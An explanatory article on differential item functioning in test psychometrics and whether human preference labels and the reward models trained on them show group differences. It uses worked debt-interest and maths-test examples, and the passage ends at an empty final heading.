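# Differential item functioning in human preference labels, and whether reward models inherit it

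## What a preference label is supposed to measure

In educational testing, a question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from different groups answer it differently despite having equal knowledge or skill in what it should measure. Testing organisations routinely check for DIF because it can make one group appear weaker than it is. The same problem can arise with chatbots, which developers train partly on people's choices between two responses. If groups understand the question behind those choices differently, the same choice means different things depending on who made it.

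Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long an unpaid debt takes to double at 20 percent interest a year. One response explains, in a dense paragraph with a formula, that it takes about 3.8 years if the lender adds interest once a year and about 3.5 years if the lender adds it monthly. The other says in three short sentences that each year adds a fifth of the debt, that five fifths make a whole, and that the debt therefore doubles in five years. The second response is much easier to read, but it is wrong because it leaves out the interest on the interest. Two raters, people who judge AI responses for a developer, have to pick the "more helpful" response. Ana, who grew up speaking English, picks the accurate one, while Tomas, who learned English at school, picks the readable one.

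### From a choice to a score

When Tomas is shown two responses to a prompt and chooses the readable one over the accurate one, the record of his choice is a preference label. Developers collect many of these labels because judging responses is easier than writing them. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written the better one themselves.

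*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the training method that became standard. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yields one comparison for every pair of responses, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its responses earned high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses in place of the raters.

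What connects the labels to the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that a rater chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The difference between the two scores equals the log-odds of choosing A. If the accurate response has a score of 1.2 and the readable one a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the model gives the accurate response a 69 percent chance of being chosen.

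Training consists of changing the scores until they fit the labels. For each label the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and the training procedure lowers its average over all labels. With the scores above, Ana's label has a loss of −ln 0.69, or 0.37, and Tomas's a loss of −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Ana's label pushes the two scores further apart. Tomas's label pushes them together, and harder, because the model had given his choice the lower probability.

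The score in these formulas depends only on the prompt and the response, with no term for the rater, whether Ana or Tomas. Researchers also discard other information before training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's raters could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. According to Lambert, almost everyone now reduces comparisons to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response.

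The resulting scores can predict raters' choices very well. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues checked how often raters had chosen the higher-scoring response at each size of score difference, and the frequencies lay close to the Bradley-Terry curve. But this check only compares the scores with the labels, so the fit would be just as close if the labels recorded something other than helpfulness.

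### Construct, impact and DIF

Test researchers use the word "construct" for the quality that a measurement should capture. Here the construct is helpfulness, and developers have defined it with varying care. Bai and colleagues told raters to choose the "more helpful and honest" response and mostly let them decide what those words meant. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters had written instructions and had to infer what the prompt's author wanted. The researchers conceded that a rater's guess could differ from what the user intended. They also had raters put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Tomas could defend his choice under the training rule but not under the evaluation rule.

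Preference labels can fail to measure even a well-defined construct. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared the plans that people preferred for answering math and trivia questions with the plans that actually helped users, as measured by how often they got the answer right and how long they took. Preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped on either measure. Reward models agreed with one another on which plan was better, often in more than 80 percent of cases, probably because they were trained on similar data. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them measures helpfulness.

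That mismatch concerns raters as a whole. When groups of raters come in, the relevant property is measurement invariance: the instrument relates to its construct in the same way in every group. *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models* gives the formal condition,

P(y | z, x) = P(y | z),

where y is the answer, z the person's level on the construct and x the person's group. For anyone who already knows z, learning x does not improve the prediction of y. In a reading test, for instance, the answers should depend on how well a pupil reads and on nothing else about the pupil. If the condition fails, the instrument has, in the words of Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, "different structures or meanings to different groups".

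A raw difference between groups does not establish such a failure. Briggs, in the textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning*, imagines a question that 62 percent of male and 48 percent of female students answer correctly. This raw gap is called impact, and it may reflect a difference in the ability that the question measures. DIF is the gap that remains between students of equal ability. Dorans and Holland (1992), in the Educational Testing Service (ETS) report *DIF Detection and Description*, describe this as the need to compare the comparable. *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models* instead uses "impact" to mean a difference between groups in the construct itself, which is one possible cause of the raw gap.

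To apply the condition to preference labels, let z be the true difference in helpfulness between two responses, y the rater's choice and x the rater's group. Suppose native speakers choose the more accurate response in 70 percent of their comparisons and second-language speakers in 55 percent. This overall gap is called impact. Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts, and if the two groups did so here, the native speakers may have seen more pairs in which the accurate response was far better. Only a gap between the groups on pairs with the same z counts as DIF.

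DIF also doesn't prove by itself that a question is unfair. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), also from ETS, gives the example of a question about breast cancer in a licensing test for nurses, which women find easier than equally skilled men do. The question is fair if every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might not be fair in a test of general knowledge. So after the statistics show a gap, someone still has to judge the reason for it, and for preference labels there are at least four possible reasons.

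### Why two groups may choose differently

Tomas may simply have made a random error. Perhaps he was tired or the choice felt close, and tomorrow he would side with Ana. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which sorts raters' responses by how much genuine preference they contain, describes a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Those scores were for a single response, but a rater that inconsistent will also be inconsistent when choosing between two. Over many labels random error mostly cancels out, but it still pulls a group's choices toward an even split, which matters when comparing groups. If careful raters choose the accurate response 80 percent of the time, a group with the same views that chooses at random four times in ten will choose it only 68 percent of the time.

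Tomas may instead have missed the mistake. In that case, he understands "helpful" as Ana does and cares as much about accuracy, but the five-year figure looked right to him. Someone reading in a second language may have less attention left for the arithmetic. Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to check facts much, and the raters often preferred responses with broken links. Their paper also includes a fluent answer about American presidential elections that gets details wrong (it gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win). Anthropic's reward models scored it far above an honest "I don't know". This is suggestive at best as evidence about raters, because researchers wrote the answer by hand and the reward models had trained only on machine-written text. Bai and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is why the models failed.

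Differences in how raters interpret the question are harder to notice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Perhaps Ana thought she was being asked which response gives the right information, and Tomas thought he was being asked which one this user could act on. Both saw the mistake, and each would make the same choice next week, so both would look reliable if they were asked the same question again. But their disagreement should disappear if they are asked which response has the correct figure.

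The disagreement would persist if Ana and Tomas differed in values. Suppose both take "more helpful" to mean that the response leaves the user better off, and both know that five years is wrong. Ana will not accept a false figure in advice about debt, while Tomas gives more weight to whether the user can follow the answer without help. No rewording would remove this disagreement without also taking the decision away from one of them. In practice, a difference in values is hard to separate from a difference in reading, because raters can interpret a vague word according to what they care about. Lambert lists it as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

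*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that random error explains less of the disagreement between raters than developers have tended to assume. In two datasets where several raters had judged each pair of responses, raters had opposed preferences on 39 percent of pairs (MultiPref) and 24 percent (HelpSteer2). The researchers then read samples of these pairs to identify possible causes of the disagreement, and a pair could have more than one. Length was the most common cause, at 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts accounted for 20 and 22 percent, and errors in a response for 14 and 24 percent. Overall, the researchers attribute most disagreement to raters' individual inclinations, not to mistakes in rating.

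This is good evidence that the raters were not just careless, but it does much less to distinguish between the other reasons. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and their agreement on the causes was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A preference for short answers, for example, could reflect how a rater interprets "helpful" or what the rater values. The analysis also did not compare groups of raters, so it is not a test for DIF. The overall agreement rates that developers publish are even less informative on this point, because any of the four reasons could produce them. Agreement was 72.6 percent among the raters who produced OpenAI's training data and about 63 percent between Anthropic's researchers and its raters.

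### What follows from the reason

Each reason calls for a different response from the developer. More labels per pair reduce random error. Where raters differ in their ability to spot mistakes, the developer should change who judges, for instance by sending questions about interest rates to people who can do the calculation. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different readings of the question call for a better question, whereas real differences in values may justify models that adapt to different users. In the debt example, it would be better to ask raters separately about correctness and ease of reading. If values divide the groups, somebody has to decide whose preferences the chatbot should serve, which is not a statistical question. A developer who mistook missed errors for a preference for simple answers could harm second-language speakers by building a chatbot that gives them simple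 but wrong answers about their debts.

Whether a difference in values between groups of raters counts as DIF depends on the construct. If the label is supposed to measure a property of the response, such as how well it would serve the person who asked, then labels that also vary with the raters' values show DIF. If it is supposed to record what the raters themselves want, the groups differ in the construct itself, and the difference in their labels is accurate. Developers who let raters decide what "helpful" means have not chosen between these two constructs.

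It is therefore still an open question whether preference labels show DIF across groups of raters, meaning that the groups choose differently on pairs that are equally far apart in helpfulness, and whether a reward model inherits that difference from its training labels. Labels could show DIF without the model inheriting it, because opposite tendencies in two groups may cancel when a developer pools their labels. A reward model may also favour short answers for reasons unrelated to its raters. Researchers can learn little from the scores alone. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on both datasets and found score differences on the disputed pairs similar to those on pairs where the raters agreed, even when they trained on every individual label rather than only the majority's choice. To show that a model has inherited a group's way of choosing, researchers have to change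 whose labels it learns from, keep the rest of the training the same, and see whether its scores change.

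## How test researchers detect an item that works differently for two groups

Test researchers have compared groups' answers to exam questions since at least the 1970s. They need to compare people of equal ability, but nobody can observe ability directly, and their methods differ mainly in how they account for it.

Suppose a maths test includes a word problem about compound interest, and second-language speakers get it right less often than native speakers. The problem shows DIF only if a gap remains between second-language and native speakers who are equally good at maths, for instance because the wording is confusing. Test researchers call each question an item. The focal group is the group an item might disadvantage, here the second-language speakers, and the reference group is the comparison group, here the native speakers.

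### The Rasch model and its curves

Item response theory is a family of models that predict a person's answer to an item from the person's ability and the item's properties. The simplest is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch presented in 1960. It gives each item a single property, its difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

A pupil whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and one unit less lowers it to 27 percent. The log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty, so both are in log-odds units, or logits. This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, with a pupil and an item in place of the two responses. (An extension, the many-facet Rasch model, also subtracts a term for the severity of whoever marks the answer.)

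Some items separate strong pupils from weak ones more sharply than others do. The two-parameter model allows for this by multiplying the difference by a discrimination parameter a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty))).

A pupil one unit above the item's difficulty has an 82 percent chance of success when a = 1.5 and a 65 percent chance when a = 0.6.

An item is free of DIF if the same curve holds for both groups. Briggs plots two ways this can fail. In his first plot, the item's discrimination is 1.2 in both groups, but its difficulty is 0 for the reference group and 0.8 for the focal group, so the focal group's curve has the same shape but lies further to the right. At ability 0, the chance of success is 50 percent for the reference group and 28 percent for the focal group. At ability 2, the chances are 92 and 81 percent. The gap in percentage points shrinks towards the ends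 of the scale, but the gap in log-odds is 0.96 at every ability, which makes this uniform DIF.

In his second plot, the difficulty is 0 in both groups, but the discrimination is 1.5 for the reference group and 0.6 for the focal group, so the curves cross, which is a case of non-uniform DIF. One unit of ability below the crossing point, 18 percent of the reference group and 35 percent of the focal group succeed. One unit above it, 82 percent of the reference group and 65 percent of the focal group do. A word problem could behave this way if confusing wording made second-language speakers' answers depend less on their maths ability.

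Researchers can measure DIF by the area between the two groups' curves. Oshima and Morris present the indices that Nambury Raju built on this idea in *An NCME Instructional Module on Raju's Differential Functioning of Items and Tests*. The area between Briggs's shifted curves is 0.8, which equals the difference in difficulty. For his crossing curves, the net area is zero because the area where the reference group does better cancels the area where the focal group does better. The total area, ignoring sign, is about 1.39. A researcher who looks only at the net area would miss the DIF in this second item.

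### Matching pupils on their scores

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to test items a method for contingency tables that Mantel and Haenszel had published in 1959. The researcher sorts pupils into levels by their total score on the test, and at each level compares the two groups' odds of answering the item correctly. Suppose the word problem produces these results:

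| Score level | Group | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reference | 40 | 60 |
| Low | Focal | 30 | 70 |
| High | Reference | 80 | 20 |
| High | Focal | 70 | 30 |

At each level, the researcher multiplies the number of correct answers in the reference group by the number of wrong answers in the focal group, and divides by the number of pupils at that level. This gives 40 × 70 / 200 = 14 for the low scorers and 80 × 30 / 200 = 12 for the high scorers, or 26 in total. The researcher then does the same with wrong answers in the reference group and correct answers in the focal group, which gives 60 × 30 / 200 = 9 and 20 × 70 / 200 = 7, or 16 in total. The common odds ratio is 26 / 16 = 1.625. At the same score level, native speakers' odds of answering correctly are about 1.6 times those of second-language speakers.

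An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The significance test gives a p-value of about 0.04 here, so chance would rarely produce a gap this large if there were no DIF.

ETS converts the odds ratio to a scale that is symmetric around zero:

delta = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio) = −2.35 × ln(1.625) ≈ −1.14.

A negative delta means the item is harder for the focal group than for comparable members of the reference group. ETS sorts items into three classes. Class A, negligible DIF, contains items whose delta is below 1 in absolute value or not significantly different from zero. Class C, large DIF, contains items whose delta is at least 1.5 in absolute value and significantly greater than 1. All other items go into class B, moderate DIF. The word problem, with a delta of −1.14, belongs in class B, so test developers can use it with caution, but they should drop a class C item unless content experts can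 justify it. With half as many pupils and the same percentages, the word problem's delta would be the same but no longer significantly different from zero, so the item would move to class A.

The effect of matching is easier to see if the focal group has more low scorers. Suppose 150 of the 200 second-language speakers score low and 50 score high, with the same percentages of correct answers at each level. The raw gap between the groups then doubles, from 10 to 20 percentage points, but the common odds ratio only falls from 1.63 to 1.60.

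Briggs applied the procedure to a 31-item maths test taken by 755 female and 745 male students, with the female students as the focal group. Male students did 7.6 percentage points better on item 8, but after matching the delta was only −0.51 and not significant. Female students did 3.1 points better on item 12, and matching widened the difference enough to put the item in class B. Of the 31 items, 28 fell into class A, three into class B and none into class C.

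Eight of the 31 items differed significantly between the groups at the 5 percent level. If no item had DIF, about one or two would still differ significantly by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, warns that when only around 5 percent of items are flagged, many of the flags may be false alarms. Chance is unlikely to explain all eight of Briggs's flags, though some may still be false alarms.

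The Rasch model gives a reason to match on the total score. Under the model, pupils with the same number of correct answers are equally likely to have answered a given item correctly, even if one of them is more able. So if every item has the same curve in both groups, and the total includes the item under study, the odds ratio will be 1 at every score. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, credits this result to Holland and Thayer. The result does not hold in general when items differ in discrimination. It also does not hold exactly for broad score levels like the two in the example, because the native speakers among the "low scorers" may have higher scores than the second-language speakers.

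### Logistic regression

Logistic regression treats the score as a number, so the researcher does not have to divide pupils into levels. The full model is

log-odds(correct) = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × group + b3 × (score × group),

where group is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The researcher starts with the score alone, then adds the group term, then the product of the two. If the group term improves the fit by more than chance would, the item shows uniform DIF. If the product term does, the gap between the groups changes with the score, which is non-uniform DIF.

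For the word problem, with low scorers coded 0 and high scorers coded 1, b2 is −0.44 and b3 is −0.10. The gap in log-odds is 0.44 among low scorers and 0.54 among high scorers. The difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.45, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. In Briggs's data, item 20 had the largest delta (−1.45). Its group effect was clear (p ≈ 0.00002) and did not detectably change with the score.

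The product term matters because the Mantel-Haenszel procedure can miss crossing curves. Suppose 100 pupils from each group at each level answer as Briggs's crossing curves predict. Among low scorers, 18 in the reference group and 35 in the focal group answer correctly. Among high scorers, the counts are 82 and 65. The two Mantel-Haenszel sums are both 20.2, which gives an odds ratio of exactly 1 and a delta of zero, whereas logistic regression with the product term would detect the reversal.

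Researchers can also replace the total score with an ability estimate from an item response model. *Child development with the D-score* describes this approach for developmental milestones such as climbing stairs. Two children may be equally advanced for their age, but the one who grows up in a place with few stairs has had less chance to practise. The item would show DIF if the group or product term in the regression still helped predict the response after adjusting for ability.

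### Comparing difficulties estimated in each group

A third method is to fit the item response model separately in each group and compare the item's difficulty directly. But ability has no natural zero, so software typically sets each group's average ability to zero, whatever the true averages are. In an example from Briggs, the true averages of two groups differ by 0.5 logits, so every item looks that much easier in the more able group, even if none has DIF.

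Researchers therefore have to shift one scale before comparing items. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, write the test statistic as

t = (difficulty in group 1 − difficulty in group 2 − c) / standard error,

where c is the size of the shift. If the word problem's two difficulty estimates differ by 0.7 and the correct shift is 0.5, only 0.2 logits of DIF remain. A value of t beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant at the 5 percent level.

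To find an item that works differently for two groups, researchers use an anchor, a set of items that they assume work alike in both. *Assessing measurement equivalence of the Danish and Dutch Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire* shows one way to choose an anchor. The researchers first assumed that every item worked alike in Danish and Dutch, and estimated how the two groups differed in their symptoms. They then held that difference fixed, let each item's parameters vary between the languages, and kept the items that showed no significant difference as anchors. Finally, they used these anchors to estimate the group difference again and tested the remaining items. They counted a difference as DIF only if it was highly significant and above a minimum size.

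### Anchors and purification

Matching on the total score also depends on an anchor, which in this case is the set of items that make up the total. Suppose five of the 20 items in the maths test have wording that confuses second-language speakers. A second-language speaker who gets 12 right is then probably better at maths than a native speaker who gets 12 right. When the researcher matches the two, an item with clear wording will look easier for second-language speakers and may be wrongly flagged for DIF.

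The usual remedy is purification, in which the researcher tests every item, removes the flagged ones from the matching score, recalculates the scores and tests again, until the same items are flagged twice in a row. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, calls this "criterion refinement". In the variant Briggs describes, flagged items stay in the test but get separate parameters for each group, so they still contribute to the ability estimates.

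Purification can go wrong if the first round is misleading. Strobl and colleagues note that testing each item against all the others assumes that DIF in one direction roughly cancels DIF in the other. If most of the DIF disadvantages the same group, false alarms become much more common. Chen and colleagues add that several DIF items can mask one another's DIF or make items without DIF appear to have it. They also object to the p-values from the final round, because researchers have already used the same data to choose the anchor.

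Purification does not help if every item disadvantages the focal group equally. The total score then falls along with scores on the item under study, and the results look just like those of a group with lower ability. Researchers need information from outside the test to tell biased items from lower ability.

### Why a flag does not settle fairness

A flagged word problem, like the breast cancer question for nurses, may still be fair, depending on what the test is meant to measure. Confusing language is a defect in an arithmetic test, but reading is part of the skill if the test measures whether pupils can handle a real loan agreement.

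A test with no DIF can still be unfair. Briggs mentions groups that have had unequal opportunities to learn the material, where the difference in ability is real but the pupils are hardly to blame for it. The effect of DIF on the total score depends on which group each item favours, since items that favour opposite groups partly offset each other, while the effects of items that favour the same group add up.

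Experts who review flagged items often cannot explain them. Bechger and Maris (2015) argue in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* that this happens because researchers ask the wrong question. In their view, it makes no sense to look for individual items with DIF.

### Only differences between items can be compared

Bechger, Maris and Verstralen first made this argument in *A Different View on DIF* (2010). The ability scale has no fixed zero, so in the Rasch model, adding 5 to every pupil's ability and to every item's difficulty leaves every predicted answer the same. With two groups, researchers can add a different number in each without changing the predictions. They can therefore use the answers to tell how far apart two items are in difficulty within a group, but not whether a single item is harder for one group than for the other.

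One example is a test of three items taken by pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school. Item 1 is 365 − 277, item 2 is (4 + 2 × 3) − 7, and item 3 asks pupils to add fractions. If the difficulty of item 1 is set to zero in each group, items 2 and 3 might have difficulties of 0.5 and 1.0 logits for primary pupils, and −1.0 and −0.5 logits for secondary pupils. Items 2 and 3 are half a logit apart in both groups, but relative to either of them, item 1 is 1.5 logits harder for secondary pupils than for primary pupils.

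There are two reasonable ways to choose an anchor. A researcher who believes that DIF items are always a minority would use items 2 and 3, and conclude that item 1 has DIF. A content expert might instead use item 1, because it tests subtraction, the only skill of the three that both groups should find easy. Item 2 requires knowing that multiplication comes before addition, and item 3 requires converting fractions. Secondary pupils understand both better, so the expert would conclude that items 2 and 3 have DIF.

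The two choices lead to different values for the same secondary pupil, but to the same predictions:

| | Anchor: items 2 and 3 | Anchor: item 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil's ability | 1.5 | 0 |
| Difficulty of item 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Difficulty of item 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Difficulty of item 3 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Chance of success on item 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success on item 2 | 73% | 73% |
| Chance of success on item 3 | 62% | 62% |

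More data would not help to choose between the two analyses. In a small sample the second tends to fit slightly better, because it does not require items 2 and 3 to be the same distance apart in both groups. But since they are the same distance apart, this advantage disappears as the sample grows.

The choice of anchor still has practical consequences, because changing it moves the whole secondary group up or down the ability scale. Bechger and colleagues set a pass mark on the scale and find that, with the same answers, half of the secondary pupils pass under the first anchor but only about 10 percent pass under the second.

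Researchers can test pairs of items without choosing an anchor. For each pair, they take the difference in difficulty within each group, subtract one group's difference from the other's, and divide by the standard error. In simulated data for the three-item test, with 200 answers per group, the statistic was significant for items 1 and 2 (4.46) and items 1 and 3 (2.86), but not for items 2 and 3 (1.62). Items whose differences in difficulty are the same in both groups form a cluster, and any cluster can serve as an anchor.

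Bechger and colleagues also compared 424 twelve-year-olds who took a 15-item section of an IQ test on a computer with 572 who took it on paper. The items looked identical, and the Rasch model fitted each group, but the items' relative difficulties differed significantly between the groups (p < 0.0001). The items seemed to fall into three clusters of seven, five and three. A standard method with purification flagged a list of DIF items, but many of them had the same difficulties relative to one another in both groups. This is good evidence that such a list can hide the structure of the data, but weaker evidence that the computer caused the differences, because the groups were convenience samples and the researchers identified the clusters by eye.

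In the 2015 paper, Bechger and Maris show that removing some items can change which of the others are classed as DIF items. They tested six items on 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers, comparing those with a vocational education with those who came straight from secondary school. When they removed two DIF items, an item that had looked sound became a DIF item, and two others stopped being DIF items. Their own method needs a lot of data. In their simulations, it could not detect even moderate DIF between a pair of items with fewer than 500 people per group.

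If clusters are real, they may measure different abilities. In the school example, the first cluster could measure plain subtraction and the second the rules that pupils learn later. Secondary school would then have improved one ability more than the other. Bechger and colleagues suggest reporting group differences separately for each cluster, instead of deleting items until one scale remains.

### Can researchers justify an anchor?

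Chen and colleagues accept that the data alone cannot separate DIF from a difference in ability. But they object that testing pairs of items does not validly test whether a particular item has DIF, which is what test developers usually need to know. They instead choose the solution with the smallest total DIF. In the three-item example, the first anchor implies 1.5 logits of DIF on one item, and the second implies 1.5 on each of two items, or 3.0 in total, so they would choose the first. When items are equally discriminating, the method is sure to find the right solution if more than half of them have no DIF.

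Strobl and colleagues instead look for the shift that concentrates DIF in as few items as possible. They measure this concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for wealth inequality. For the three-item example, the index is 0.67 with the first anchor and 0.33 with the second, so their method also selects the first. But if researchers plot the index for every possible shift, the second anchor appears as a lower peak, which suggests there may be another cluster. In *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, Halpin proposes a further method that does not require researchers to choose anchor items in advance.

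Both the smallest-total rule and the assumption that DIF items are a minority favour the explanation in which fewer items have DIF. Bechger and Maris call this an opinion that no data can confirm or refute. It also has the odd consequence that the same item could have DIF in a test where few others behave like it, but not in a test where most do. Strobl and colleagues agree that researchers cannot check beforehand whether DIF items are a minority, but they find the assumption plausible for many tests because experts have put so much work into the items. This defence is reasonable for a carefully prepared exam, but much weaker for material that nobody has screened for this purpose, such as ordinary chatbot responses.

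## Applying the method to pairwise comparisons

An examiner uses a pupil's answer to a test question to measure the pupil's ability. When raters choose between two responses, researchers can use the labels to measure either how well the raters spot the better response or how good the responses are. Researchers have to decide which to measure before they look for DIF, because a gap between groups of raters can be DIF if they are measuring the responses, but a difference in ability if they are measuring the raters.

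### When one response is verifiably better

Anyone with a calculator can check which response about the debt is accurate. For a pair like this, a researcher can treat the rater as the examinee, the pair as a test item, and the choice of the accurate response as a correct answer. If several hundred native speakers and several hundred second-language speakers judge the same 20 such pairs, each rater gets a score, and the Mantel-Haenszel procedure and logistic regression work as they do for a maths test. The debt pair shows DIF if second-language speakers choose the accurate response less often than native speakers who did equally well on the other pairs.

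Guessing is a bigger problem here than in most exams, because a rater who misses an error still picks the accurate response about half the time. A rater who can spot 10 of the 20 errors will score 15 on average, and one who can spot 12 will score 16, but luck alone easily moves a score by a point or two, so raters with the same score may differ considerably in ability. If one group is better at spotting errors overall, some of that advantage will remain after matching and can look like DIF.

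Now suppose that second-language speakers miss more errors than native speakers in all 20 pairs, and to the same degree. Matching removes this gap, so the researcher reports a difference in ability and no DIF. But for a developer who uses the same labels to measure the responses, the gap is DIF, because the label depends on the rater's group even though the difference in quality between two responses is the same whoever reads them.

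### When the label measures the response

Most prompts have no answer that a researcher can look up, and even the responses in the debt pair differ in readability as well as accuracy. In these cases, researchers measure the response instead of the pupil, and the raters become part of the measuring instrument.

Some differences between raters do no harm. Suppose a rater approves of a response according to the Rasch model, with log-odds equal to the response's quality minus the rater's harshness. If Tomas approves of exactly one of two responses, i and j, the log-odds that it is i are

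(quality of i − harshness) − (quality of j − harshness) = quality of i − quality of j.

A rater's harshness cancels in a pairwise comparison, leaving the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations of the model, including this one. A group of raters who are two points harsher towards everything will make the same choices as a lenient group, although they would give lower marks on a rating scale.

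Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that pairwise comparisons lose information about how much a rater likes the options overall. Two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other likes none. If second-language speakers found both explanations of the debt useless, their preference labels would not show it. For the same reason, a rater characteristic such as age can enter the model only in combination with a property of the options, for example if older raters like long responses more than younger raters do.

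Harshness towards only some kinds of response does not cancel. Test researchers call this differential rater functioning, and the Bradley-Terry model needs extra terms to describe it. If response i appears first and response j second, the log-odds that a rater from group g chooses i are

a_g × [(q_i − q_j) + w_g × (x_i − x_j)] + p_g.

Here q is the quality that the label should measure. It is a property of the response, so it is the same for all groups. The feature x is something researchers can measure directly, such as length. The weight w_g is the credit that group g gives the feature beyond anything it contributes to quality, and it is negative if the group marks the feature down. The factor a_g is the group's consistency, or how reliably its raters choose the response they judge to be better. When a_g is zero, they ignore the responses. The term p_g is the group's lean towards whichever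 response appears first.

In the debt example, suppose the accurate response is 0.8 better in quality and one unit (50 words) longer. If native speakers have a consistency of 1 and put no extra weight on length, their log-odds of choosing the accurate response are 0.8, which is a 69 percent chance. If second-language speakers are equally consistent but put a weight of −0.6 on length, their log-odds are 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is a 55 percent chance.

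The lean towards the first position works like home advantage in sport, which *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) takes as the starting point for models of this kind. With a lean of 0.2, native speakers would choose the accurate response 73 percent of the time when it came first and 65 percent of the time when it came second. Researchers can measure the lean by showing the same pair in both orders. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of everything in the formula except the lean, p_g, so averaging the log-odds of choosing whichever response comes first across the two orders gives the lean.

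The terms correspond to the types of DIF in a test. If the groups differ only in their weight on length, the gap in log-odds between them is the same for all pairs with the same difference in length, however close the responses are in quality. This is uniform DIF. If the groups differ only in consistency, the gap grows with the difference in quality, which is non-uniform DIF. A weight on length that both groups share is not DIF, even though it makes the labels a worse measure of quality.

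Labels can fit the Bradley-Terry model well and still show differential item functioning. Apart from the lean, the formula is the difference between two numbers, one for each response, and each number already includes the group's weight on length. Each group's labels could therefore fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly even if the two models scored the same responses differently.

### What researchers cannot learn from the labels

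Only the difference between the two groups' weights is estimable. To see why, take any number c, add c times its length to the quality of every response, and subtract c from the weight of both groups. The changes cancel inside the brackets, so every predicted choice stays the same. In the debt example, with c = −0.6, there are two equally good accounts of the same labels:

| | Native speakers judge quality alone | Second-language speakers judge quality alone |
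|---|---|---|
| Difference in quality | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Native speakers' weight on length | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second-language speakers' weight on length | −0.6 | 0 |
| Native speakers choose the accurate response | 69% | 69% |
| Second-language speakers choose the accurate response | 55% | 55% |

In the left column, second-language speakers penalise a good response for being long, while in the right column, native speakers overrate a long response that is only slightly better. The two groups' weights differ by 0.6 in both columns, so more labels would make that estimate more precise but would not show which group departs from the construct. Researchers need information from outside the labels to decide that, as they do when choosing an anchor in a maths test.

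Yan gives the general rule that a feature's weight is not identifiable if the feature is a fixed property of the objects and the model also has a free score for each object. A difference in weight between groups can still be identified, because it changes the choices the groups make about the same pair. But if both groups overrate length by 0.5, the quality scores absorb the error, and comparing the groups will not reveal it.

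The unit of the scale is also arbitrary. Doubling all the qualities and weights and halving the consistencies leaves the predictions unchanged, so researchers can only estimate how consistent one group is relative to another. They might set native speakers' consistency to 1 and express everything else in that unit.

A single pair is also not enough to tell a difference in weight from a difference in consistency. Second-language speakers would choose the accurate response 55 percent of the time if they had no extra weight on length but a consistency of 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.8 is also 0.2. The two explanations make different predictions for other pairs. In the following table, native speakers choose the better response 69 percent of the time in every row, and the other columns give the predicted rate for second-language speakers:

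| The better response is | If they mark down length | If they choose less consistently |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words longer | 55% | 55% |
| The same length | 69% | 55% |
| 50 words shorter | 80% | 55% |

If the accurate response in every pair is also the longer one, researchers could mistake tired raters for raters who dislike long answers. To tell them apart, researchers need some pairs in which the accurate response is shorter.

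Even then, a single consistency factor only approximates carelessness. Choosing at random four times in ten lowers a careful rate of 80 percent to 68 percent, as before, and a careful rate of 95 percent to 77 percent. The first change divides the log-odds by about 1.8 and the second by about 2.4. No constant value of a_g fits both, so if a_g is held constant, some of the remaining misfit may appear as an effect of length or another feature.

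### One label per pair

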